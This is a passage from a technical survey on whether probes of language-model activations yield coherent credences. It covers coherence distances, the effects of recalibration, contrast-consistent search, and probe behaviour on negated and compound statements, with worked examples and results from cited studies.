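Andrews stresses that this check is exhaustive, so if a set of credences passes, no other test of the same credences can show it to be incoherent. But the number of worlds can double with each added statement, from four for two statements to more than a million for twenty, so the check suits small groups of statements.

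The researcher also has to decide which worlds are possible. If B were "Surat is in Pakistan", A and B could not both be true, so coherence would require that p(A) + p(B) not exceed 1. A model that didn't know this could fail the test through ignorance of geography. Li, He and Li (2026) address this in *Beyond Calibration* by writing the relationship into every question. They give a model three labels for a text, state that exactly one applies, and ask about each label separately, so that each rule follows from the wording alone.

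### Distance to the nearest coherent set

A yes-or-no test of coherence isn't very informative for credences with many decimal places. Dies and colleagues, whose probes also return a probability of "neither", found that for every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of groups of related credences were exactly coherent. Most were fairly close, though, with a median distance from coherence of 0.015 for city locations, 0.052 for medical uses of drugs and 0.062 for word definitions.

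Measuring such a distance means finding the coherent set that differs least from the probe's credences. Hess and Levine write the incoherence of credences q₁, …, qₙ as

$$L^*(q) = \min_{p \text{ coherent}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(p_i, q_i)$$

where ℓ measures how far apart two credences are. With squared differences, ℓ(p, q) = (p − q)², the solution for the example is:

| Sentence | Probe credence | Nearest coherent credence |
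|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8375 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7375 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.6625 |
| A or B | 0.85 | 0.9125 |

Each credence changes by 0.0625, a quarter of the sum-rule error, so L* is 4 × 0.0625² ≈ 0.0156. Keeping the credences in A and B fixed and raising the other two to 0.7 and 1 would also make the set coherent, but the sum of squared changes would be about twice as large. Dies and colleagues report the root-mean-square change, the square root of L*/n, which is 0.0625 here.

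The negation gap is twice the root-mean-square distance to the nearest coherent pair of credences, because reaching that pair moves each credence by half the gap, as in the accuracy argument. A negation gap of 0.1 is therefore the same violation as a root-mean-square distance of 0.05.

Hess and Levine also consider measures based on the logarithmic score, under which errors near 0 and 1 cost more. One is

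$$\ell(p,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

By the logarithmic measure, the pair (0.99, 0.11) is almost six times as incoherent as (0.55, 0.55), although both pairs sum to 1.1. The choice of measure also affects which coherent set is nearest. For three rewordings of one statement with credences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the nearest coherent credence is the average, 0.3, under squared differences and 0.27 under the logarithmic measure. The logarithmic measure makes sense if overconfidence is the main worry, but a few extreme credences can dominate it.

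Averaging over sentences can hide a violation. Adding twelve unrelated sentences with coherent credences to the example would halve its root-mean-square distance, to 0.031, without making the original credences any more coherent. Distances are comparable only when they come from the same kinds of sentences.

A large distance does guarantee that some of the credences are wrong. If the sum rule is off by 0.25, the four credences must differ from any coherent set, including the right one, by at least 0.25 in total. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested a similar relation in the stated probabilities of seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, by comparing each model's direct estimate with one assembled from its answers to simpler questions. Within every model, larger disagreements between the two estimates went with larger errors in the direct estimate (rank correlations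 of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this correlation is automatic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The disagreement also doesn't show which estimate is wrong. On the questions where the two estimates disagreed most, the direct estimate was usually worse for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the assembled estimate was usually worse for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Fitting several probes together

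Probes can also be trained to reduce the distance from coherence. Contrast-consistent search, which fits a direction to pairs of opposite statements, already includes the squared negation gap in its loss. Hess and Levine propose extending this method to several probes, one per layer, applied to many related sentences in several wordings. Training would minimise the distance from all the resulting credences to a single coherent set.

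Suppose a probe at layer 12 returns 0.9 for A and 0.1 for not-A, while a probe at layer 20 returns 0.4 and 0.6. Each probe has a negation gap of 0, but the two are far from coherent when fitted jointly. The nearest shared credences are 0.65 and 0.35, so every credence has to move by 0.25.

Hess and Levine use several probes because they suspect that a language model's beliefs come from internal heuristics that sometimes conflict, and that each probe might pick up one of them. If the joint distance is small, the heuristics mostly agree, and one might say that the model has beliefs about these statements. If it is large, the model may have no such beliefs, or the probes may have found the wrong heuristics. This is only a proposal, and their worked example is about guessing a missing letter in English words. Anyone who tried the method would need to measure coherence on new sentences, because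 probes trained to be coherent will tend to look coherent on their training data.

### Scoring a probe over many sentences

Incoherence can be averaged over many sentences using either absolute or signed errors. Li and colleagues report both for 480 pairs of opposite statements. For Qwen3.8-27B's output probabilities, the average negation gap, which is absolute, was 0.293, and the signed average of p(A) + p(not-A) − 1 was −0.264. The two are close in magnitude, so nearly all the errors were in the same direction. The model gave too little probability to "yes", and in 196 pairs it favoured "no" for both statements. If the gap had been the same but the signed average near 0, the errors would have been in both directions and roughly cancelled out, which would need a different explanation.

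Some incoherence is only sensitivity to wording. Potash asked some questions in three wordings and separated the two. If rᵢₖ is the violation for question i in wording k, r̄ᵢ is its average over the wordings and σ² is the variance between wordings, then the size of the persistent violation is

$$\sqrt{\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}\ }$$

Subtracting σ²/3 removes the noise that remains after averaging over three wordings, and a negative difference is set to 0. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average violation, 0.26 in log-odds, but Gemini's persistent part was 0.28 and GLM's was 0.11, too small to distinguish from 0. Separating the persistent part from the noise helps diagnose a probe's incoherence, but a probe that is coherent only after averaging over wordings has still failed a coherence test.

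Confidence can also make a probe look coherent. If a probe returns 0.99 for well-known truths and 0.01 for their negations, each pair of credences sums to 1, but the probe could achieve this just by sorting easy sentences into true and false. Potash therefore kept only questions whose correct probabilities were between 0.1 and 0.9, and Li and colleagues repeated their comparison on pairs where both systems gave similar probabilities. Researchers test most probes on settled facts, and they could take a similar precaution by reporting coherence separately for credences near 0.5.

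### Which tests survive recalibration?

Researchers often recalibrate a probe by applying a fitted increasing function to its outputs. This can change whether the probe is coherent, and the effect depends on the coherence rule.

Recalibrating credences with an increasing function can't break a rule that only compares two of them. If p(A and B) ≤ p(A), the recalibrated credences stay in that order, and equal credences stay equal. A strictly increasing function can't repair a violation either. If a probe gives "A and B" a higher credence than A, it will still do so after any such recalibration. A function with flat stretches could hide the violation by giving both the same value.

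Adding a constant to a probe's scores can break the negation rule, which requires the credences in A and not-A to sum to 1. Let s and t be the probe's scores for A and not-A, before the logistic function σ turns them into credences. Since 1 − σ(s) = σ(−s), the credences sum to 1 exactly when t = −s. Multiplying both scores by the same number keeps them opposite, so the credences still sum to 1. For example, scores of 2 and −2 give credences of 0.88 and 0.12, and doubling the scores gives 0.98 and 0.02. But adding 1 to the original scores gives 3 and −1, with credences of 0.95 and 0.27 and a gap of 0.22. Conversely, if a probe's scores for opposite statements always add up to 2, subtracting 1 from every score removes all the gaps.

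Multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves a gap of zero unchanged but can change any other gap. Scores of 2 and −1 have a gap of 0.15. Dividing both scores by 10 reduces the gap to about 0.025, because both credences move close to 0.5. Multiplying them by 10 reduces it to about 0.00005, because one credence goes almost to 1 and the other almost to 0. A small average gap can therefore come from the scale of the scores.

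The sum rule generally survives neither change. Take a coherent set with the same p(A) and p(B) as before:

| | A | B | A and B | A or B | Sum-rule error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Scores doubled | 0.988 | 0.941 | 0.900 | 0.997 | 0.03 |
| 2 subtracted from every score | 0.549 | 0.351 | 0.289 | 0.720 | 0.11 |

Doubling also breaks the lower bound for "and", since 0.988 + 0.941 − 1 = 0.929 and the conjunction gets only 0.900.

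If an increasing recalibration function g changes any credence, it makes some coherent set incoherent. Suppose g keeps every coherent set coherent, and consider n statements of which exactly one is true, each with a credence of 1/n. Their recalibrated credences must still sum to 1, so g(1/n) = 1/n. The credence that one of the first k statements is true is k/n, and after recalibration it must equal the sum of those k statements' recalibrated credences, so g(k/n) = k/n. Therefore g leaves every fraction from 0 to 1 unchanged and, because it is increasing, every other credence too.

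Recalibrating a perfectly coherent but badly calibrated probe with a single curve may therefore make its credences incoherent. Researchers should report the negation gap and the sum-rule error before and after recalibration. They need to report violations of order only once, provided the curve has no flat stretches.

### Why a few sentence forms make a weak test

A probe that returns 0.5 for every sentence has a negation gap of 0. It also satisfies the sum rule, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the bounds for "and" and "or". It passes the linear-programming check on A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" too, because a weight of 0.5 on the world where both A and B are true and 0.5 on the world where neither is true produces these credences.

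Splitting A into two cases exposes it. Either A is true along with B or it is true without B, so

$$p(A) = p(A \text{ and } B) + p(A \text{ and not-}B)$$

The constant probe assigns 0.5 to each of the three sentences, so the left side is 0.5 and the right side adds up to 1. The nearest coherent credences are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the probe's root-mean-square distance from them is 0.167. Its distance on the earlier four sentences was 0.

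Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, explain why some rules do not detect this kind of failure. If the reported credences are coherent ones pulled part of the way towards 0.5, each original credence θ becomes (1 − k)θ + k/2. In a rule whose credences should sum to 0, such as p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) − p(A or B) = 0, each plus term then adds k/2 to the error and each minus term subtracts k/2. This sum rule has two of each, so the pull cancels. The rule for splitting A has one credence on one side and two on the other, so it is off by k/2. The negation rule does not detect the pull either, because its two original credences sum to 1, so shrinking them removes k in total and the two added amounts of k/2 restore it.

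GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two LLaMA-2 models showed the pattern this account predicts when asked for the probabilities of weather and political events in 2025. Their errors grew with the imbalance between plus and minus terms, as people's errors do. These were stated probabilities, but a probe with too little training data could easily have a similar problem, since the usual penalty on large weights pulls its credences towards 0.5.

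The sum rule also fails to detect a probe that gives both "A and B" and "A or B" the average of p(A) and p(B), because such a probe would satisfy the rule for every pair of statements. With credences of 0.9 and 0.8, both compounds would get 0.85, which is above the maximum of 0.8 for the conjunction and below the minimum of 0.9 for the disjunction. This probe violates the bounds, but the constant probe satisfies them, so a good test needs both the bounds and a rule with unequal numbers of terms on its two sides.

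Contrast-consistent search adds a different safeguard, a penalty equal to the square of the smaller credence in each pair of opposites, so returning 0.5 for both incurs a penalty of 0.25. This also penalizes justified uncertainty, such as a credence of 0.5 in a fair coin landing heads. Adding sentences such as "A and not-B" avoids that problem but makes the test depend on how well the probe handles "not".

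## Do probe credences respect negation?

A probe respects negation if its credences in a statement and in the statement's negation sum to about 1. Most experiments on negation since 2022 have instead measured how often a probe classifies negated sentences correctly, counting a credence above 0.5 as "true". A probe can do well on one test and badly on the other. If it gives 0.9 to a true statement and 0.4 to its negation, it classifies both correctly, but the credences sum to 1.3, a negation gap of 0.3. A probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it has no gap, but it is right only about half the time.

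### Contrast-consistent search

The early work, from 2022 to 2024, used models that are now several generations old. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a probe without truth labels. They reasoned that truth follows rules that few other features of a sentence do, such as the rule that a claim and its opposite can't both be true. The method looks for a direction in the activations that follows this rule.

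The method starts from a yes–no question, such as "Are cats mammals?". The researcher makes two copies, ends one with "Yes" and the other with "No", and records the activation at the last token of each.

The two activations differ both because one text is true and the other false and because the texts end in different words. A probe could satisfy the rule by detecting the last word, giving 1 to every "Yes" and 0 to every "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Suppose that along some direction the "Yes" texts average 5 and the "No" texts average −5. After the subtraction both groups average 0, and only the variation within each group remains, including any variation due to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method then assumes truth is the most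 prominent difference left.

A logistic probe turns the two activations into credences p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average over all questions of

$$L = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is the squared negation gap. The second is small only if at least one of the two credences is close to 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
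| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A probe could reach a loss of 0 by returning 0.5 for every text if the loss had only the first term, or by returning 0 for every text if it had only the second. With both terms, the loss reaches 0 only if one credence in each pair is 1 and the other is 0. A probe that could not distinguish the two texts in a pair would do best by returning 0.4 for both, with a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2 and a negation gap of 0.2.

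Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues score both readings against the labels and keep the better one, so the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%. To answer a question, they average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. This is sensible for classification, but it hides incoherence, because credences of 0.9 in a statement and 0.4 in its negation become 0.75.

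The method was tested on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Excluding T0, which had already been trained on most of the datasets, its average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment that balanced the two possible answers, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The method did best on UnifiedQA (82.1%) and worst on GPT-J (61.7%), the only one of the six that, like today's chat models, processes text strictly from left to right.

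These figures measure accuracy, and they concern negation by template, where the claim stays the same and only the appended "Yes" or "No" changes. A sentence like "Cats are not mammals" is harder, because the model has to compute how "not" changes the claim before the sentence ends.

### Adding "not" to the sentence

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published a probe that does use labels. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a small neural network, with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, that reads activations from OPT-6.7b or Llama 2-7b. Azaria and Mitchell wrote 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising one subject's vocabulary. *Lies, Damned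 Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, reports 71% accuracy for the probe and 53% for asking the model directly after showing it five examples.

Few of the statements contained "not". Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed the four conditions on belief, saw negation as an easy way to test whether the probe had found truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), they rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30b, a model with 60 layers, and negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

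| Accuracy (%) | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts, with negated companies in training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies, with negated facts in training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

When the training data had no added negations, accuracy on negated facts was 37–41%, well below chance. A probe that ignored "not" would give a sentence and its negation the same credence, so it would be wrong about the negation whenever it was right about the original. Its accuracy on negated facts would be about 18%. The higher observed accuracy suggests that "not" did change the probe's output, though often by too little to reverse it.

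Adding negations to the training data helped less than one might expect. The probes in the third row were trained on the affirmative version of every test sentence and on 550 negated statements about companies, but reached only 53–60%. However, these negations made up only about 3% of the training data, so a probe could misclassify most of them without raising its overall loss much. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences. They expect more negations to produce better probes, but doubt that any set of labelled sentences could rule out every such feature.

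Their experiment measured accuracy, not the gap, but the accuracies imply that many pairs were incoherent. If a probe classifies a sentence correctly and its negation incorrectly, both credences are on the same side of 0.5 and can't sum to 1. At layer 56, accuracy was 82.1% on facts and 37.3% on negated facts. If the probe was equally accurate on the facts whose negations were tested, at least about 45% of the pairs were on the same side of 0.5. The accuracies don't show how large these violations were, because a pair with credences of 0.51 and 0.52 counts the same as one with 0.99 and 0.98.

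Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search on pairs made of a statement and its version containing "not". Here they did report the gap, because the first term of the loss is the gap squared. The table below gives the square root of that term's average, which is a typical size for the gap.

| Layer | Typical negation gap | Average credence without "not" | Average credence with "not" | Accuracy |
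|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.10 | 0.389 | 0.601 | 50.2% |
| 56 | 0.04 | 0.990 | 0.012 | 56.8% |
| 60 | 0.07 | 0.968 | 0.035 | 55.2% |

The probes were nearly coherent but nearly useless for telling true sentences from false ones. At layers 56 and 60, they gave almost every sentence without "not" a credence near 1 and almost every sentence with "not" a credence near 0. At layer 52, they separated sentences by some other feature that was also unrelated to truth.

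Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this. It does ensure that no linear score has a different average in the two groups on the data used for the subtraction. But the probes in the table had a hidden layer of 100 units, and a nonlinear probe can still tell two groups apart by how their activations vary around the average. That may explain part of the failure, although Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results with a variety of methods and settings. (Many features other than truth can satisfy this loss, as they also prove.)

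They point out that even a successful probe of this kind wouldn't return credences, because the loss favours 0.99 and 0.01 over 0.6 and 0.4 however uncertain the language model is. The probe's output is at best a guide to which statements the model accepts.

### One direction for truth and one that flips

To investigate why a probe might do worse than chance on negated sentences, Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of LLaMA-2 models along the directions in which the activations vary most. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated clearly along one direction, and so did their negations, but the angle between the two directions depended on the layer. In early layers the directions were opposite, so true affirmative statements lay at the same end as false negated ones. In later layers they were at right angles, and later still they lined up.

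Their explanation is that a model represents truth along with other features that only sometimes agree with it. One such feature may be how closely a sentence's terms are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are as closely associated in "Beijing is not in China", which is false, as in "Beijing is in China", which is true. Close association goes with truth in affirmative sentences, so a probe can't distinguish the two there, but it goes with falsehood in negated sentences.

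This suggests training on both kinds of sentence, so that a feature that reverses with "not" no longer helps. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements to the training data improved accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes did better on negated translations such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". The problem isn't limited to the word "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" also separated in opposite directions, while in LLaMA-2-70B they shared one. These experiments measured accuracy and the directions of separation, not the gap. (Marks and Tegmark also altered activations to see whether the models use these directions.)

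Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this picture into a model with two directions. The first, t_G, points from false to true in all sentences. The second, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. They approximate an activation as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau n\, t_P$$

Here μ is the average activation of sentences with the same topic and form, τ is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and n is 1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. True and false sentences therefore differ along t_G + t_P when they are affirmative and along t_G − t_P when they are negated.

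A two-dimensional example shows how a probe's scores can reverse on negated sentences. Let μ be 0, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A mean-difference probe trained only on affirmative sentences points along (1, 2). Its weights are (0.4, 0.8) when scaled to give those sentences scores of 2 and −2. A mean-difference probe trained on all four kinds of sentence has weights (2, 0), because the second coordinate cancels out.

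| Sentence | Activation | Credence, affirmative training only | Credence, training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surat is in India (true) | (1, 2) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Surat is in Peru (false) | (−1, −2) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Surat is not in Peru (true) | (1, −2) | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Surat is not in India (false) | (−1, 2) | 0.77 | 0.12 |

The first probe gets every affirmative sentence right and every negated one wrong. Its credences in "Surat is in India" and "Surat is not in India" sum to 1.65, when they should sum to 1. The second probe's credences do sum to 1.

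The result depends on the lengths of the two directions, since

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If t_P is longer than t_G, the directions for affirmative and negated sentences point broadly in opposite ways. If the lengths are equal, they are at right angles, and if t_P is shorter, they point broadly the same way. The change that Marks and Tegmark saw across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B is what this model predicts if t_P shrinks relative to t_G as the text moves through the network. Keeping the scores on affirmative sentences at 2 and −2, a probe trained only on those sentences behaves as follows:

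| Length of t_P relative to t_G | Credence in negated truths | Credence in negated falsehoods | Accuracy on negated sentences | Negation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | chance | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 100% | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 100% | 0 |

In the third row, the probe classifies every sentence correctly, including negations, but still has a gap of 0.11. A probe's credences can therefore be somewhat incoherent even with perfect accuracy and no noise.

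Bürger and colleagues tested the two-direction model mainly on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, using statements on six topics and their negations. On topics left out of training, t_G separated true from false almost perfectly for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, the AUC was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones, meaning that t_P almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. They found a similar pair of directions in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-27B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and the base version of LLaMA3-8B.

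When the training data contained equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, accuracy on new topics was 94.6% for logistic probes, 92.2% for mean-difference probes and 84.8% for contrast-consistent search. Levinstein and Herrmann found far lower accuracy, 50–57%, with the same kind of pairs. The two studies used different models, sentences, probes and layers (layer 12 in LLaMA3-8B and layers 52, 56 and 60 in LLaMA 30b). Contrast-consistent search can therefore find truth despite negation inside the sentence, but its success depends on choices that its loss does not guide. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* proposes that transfer from affirmative to negated sentences depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

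The probes' thresholds are a more worrying problem for coherence. Bürger and colleagues also built a classifier that adds a separate direction for whether a sentence is negated, because affirmative and negated sentences need slightly different thresholds. On statements about cities, this classifier made about 200 errors, all of them false statements that it labeled true. The direction t_G still ranked every true statement above every false one, so only the threshold failed to carry over to the new topic. They found the same kind of failure on negated statements about cities. For example, the classifier also labeled the false statement "The city of Kalininskiy is not in Russia" true.

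A wrong threshold amounts to adding a constant to every score, which can break the negation rule. Bürger and colleagues report AUCs and accuracies but not the sums of the credences in a statement and its negation, so we don't know how far their probes depart from the rule.

### Combining both kinds of negation

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (AAAI 2026) combine the two kinds of negation in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They pair a harmful statement with a safe one and add "Yes" or "No" to each, giving four texts per pair. They train contrast-consistent search on these texts and check whether agreeing with the safe statement receives about the same score as disagreeing with the harmful one.

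One dataset has 625 pairs in which one statement is the negation of the other. The word "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a probe that only detected "not" would hardly separate them. Another dataset has 622 pairs and mixes negations with looser contrasts, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Coherent credences in the looser pairs needn't sum to 1, because both statements could be false.

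Write a⁺ and a⁻ for the scores of the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and b⁺ and b⁻ for those of the harmful one. The study defines two measures:

$$PC = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a^+ - b^-)^2 + (a^- - b^+)^2\right]\cdot \mathrm{sign}(a^+ - b^+)\cdot \mathrm{sign}(b^- - a^-)$$

$$CI = a^+ b^+ + a^- b^-$$

Polar consistency (PC) should be close to 0. It is negative if the probe favours the safe statement under one ending and the harmful statement under the other. The contradiction index (CI) is high if the probe gives high scores both to agreeing with the safe statement and to agreeing with the harmful one, or to disagreeing with both. Sadiekh and colleagues add the CI because even a probe that returned about 0.5 for everything would have a PC of about 0.

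Neither measure is the negation gap, as three invented sets of scores show:

| Scores | a⁺ | a⁻ | b⁺ | b⁻ | PC | CI | Negation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent and confident | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Incoherent | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The incoherent set does as well as the coherent one on PC and better on the contradiction index (CI). CI falls when scores are low, even if they sum to much less than 1, and it penalises uncertainty even when the scores are coherent. Sadiekh and colleagues say that the scores aren't probabilities in the classical sense and may not sum to 1 across contradictory statements.

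They applied the measures to 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. The larger ones were versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma, and the smaller ones included GPT-2 and DeBERTa. Probes separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of the larger models' layers, but in only 1.6% of the smaller models' layers. In the larger models' layers that reached this accuracy, the median PC was 0.055 and the median CI was 0.410. A perfectly coherent probe with scores of about 0.71 and 0.29 would also have a CI of 0.41, so the median CI could reflect caution, contradiction or both. Models with instruction tuning or other relevant fine-tuning generally had higher accuracy and lower PC and CI than models without it.

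The most informative part of the study is a control that replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, the two measures changed little between negated and rephrased pairs (by 0.030 for PC and 0.073 for CI on average). They changed much more between the data with "not" and the data without it (0.274 and 0.322). The probes' scores therefore depend on more than the presence of an extra word. This is some evidence that newer models' activations reflect how negation changes a claim's meaning, at least for claims about harm. But a probe that separates harmful from safe statements may be measuring harmfulness rather than truth, and the control doesn't test whether the credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1.

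### Measuring the gap directly

Li and colleagues do measure the sum, but for probabilities that models output rather than for a probe. Qwen3.8-27B's output probabilities had a gap of 0.293 on 480 pairs. On the same pairs, its stated probabilities had an average gap of 0.122. Jev, a model designed to return decisions of a specified type, had an average gap of 0.064.

The average gap doesn't show which system does better on each kind of failure. The stated probabilities missed a sum of 1 by more than 0.1 in 11.9% of pairs, and Jev's did in 19.0%. But the stated probabilities were on the same side of 0.5 in 57 pairs, compared with 32 for Jev. Qwen usually wrote 0.95 or 0.05. A pair of these values sums to exactly 1 if they differ and misses by 0.9 if they are the same, so Qwen's failures were few but large. A probe with very confident outputs could show the same pattern, so a test should report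 how many pairs are on the same side of 0.5 as well as the average gap.

The consistency losses that Levinstein and Herrmann report for probes measure the gap directly, but they come from a method that trains it to be small. A stronger test would train a probe with truth labels on both affirmative and negated sentences, then apply it separately to each sentence of a pair on a new topic, keeping the surrounding text the same. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) examined three kinds of probe on four language models and found that irrelevant preceding text could still shift the probability a probe gave a sentence considerably. Putting a statement and its negation after different texts could therefore create a gap unrelated to the negation.

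Three-class probes, such as those Dies and colleagues use, need a different rule. Negating a sentence should swap its probabilities of "true" and "false" and leave "neither" unchanged. If a probe gives A probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for "true", "false" and "neither", it should give not-A 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The two probabilities of "true" then sum to 0.8, which is coherent because the probe gives "neither" the other 0.2. The two-class formula would show a negation gap here, even for a probe that handles "not" perfectly, whenever the probe gives some probability to "neither".

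## Do probe credences respect conjunction, disjunction and conditionals?

To judge a sentence with "and" or "or", a language model has to combine the truth values of two statements. The obvious coherence test is to read a probe's credences in A, B and "A and B", then check whether the credence in the conjunction lies within the bounds set by the other two. Researchers have more often tested whether a probe trained on simple statements can tell true compound statements from false ones, which doesn't show whether its credences are coherent.

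### From simple statements to compounds

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports a test of this kind on eight models: Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, each in a base and a chat or instruction-tuned version. The statements covered six topics (animals, cities, chemical elements, scientific facts, inventors and Spanish–English translations) and came in affirmative, negated, conjunctive and disjunctive forms. The researchers trained four kinds of probe: logistic, mean-difference, a support vector machine with Platt scaling, and a small neural network.

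The probes read each model at one layer, the one where activations for true and false statements differed most relative to the variation within each group. In Llama-3.1-8B this ratio peaked at layer 12 (counting from 0). In Llama-2-7B it had a clear peak only for translations. To check that the probes weren't creating the pattern, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained probes on statements about animals. The AUCs on held-out statements were 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the model with its trained weights.

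To test negation, they trained probes on a topic's affirmative statements and tested them on those statements' negations, counting any AUC above 0.5 as a success.

| Models | Topics with an AUC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

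The researchers conclude that only more capable models have a consistent direction for truth, and that in those models the choice of probe hardly matters. In the two-direction model from the work on negation, this would mean that more capable models have a shorter direction that flips with "not", relative to the general truth direction. The trend is plausible, but 0.5 is a low bar, and the Llama-3.1 models differ from the Llama-2 models in training data as well as capability. Failure at one layer also doesn't rule out success at another.

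For compounds, the probes were trained on all the simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested on pairs of affirmative statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four probes ranked true compounds above false ones more often than chance. They did better on conjunctions than on disjunctions for animals, elements and translations, possibly because "or" is harder for the model to interpret. Probes again did better on both kinds of compound in models with greater general capability.

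### Perfect ranking, incoherent credences

A probe could succeed on these compounds without responding to "and" or "or" at all. Suppose that a probe gives every true simple statement 0.9 and every false one 0.1, and gives every compound the average of its two parts:

| Parts | Credence in the compound | Coherent range for "A and B" | Coherent range for "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.9 to 1 |
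| One true | 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Neither true | 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

True conjunctions all get 0.9 and false ones get 0.5 or 0.1, so the AUC for conjunctions is 1. True disjunctions get 0.9 or 0.5 and false ones all get 0.1, so the AUC for disjunctions is also 1. But when exactly one part is true, 0.5 is 0.4 too high for the conjunction and 0.4 too low for the disjunction. Pooling the two kinds of compound would lower the AUC only to 0.875, assuming all combinations of true and false parts were equally common.

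Counting correct classifications instead would show that this particular probe fails, since a credence of 0.5 can't be right for both compounds, but it wouldn't test whether credences stay within the bounds. Suppose A and B are both true. A probe that gives them 0.7 each and "A and B" 0.95 classifies all three correctly, though the conjunction can be at most 0.7. Credences of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 are coherent, but they misclassify the conjunction.

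*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports AUCs for compound statements but doesn't compare the probe's credences in them with its credences in the simple statements they combine. The researchers could make this comparison using the activations they already have for both kinds of statement.

### From statements to answers

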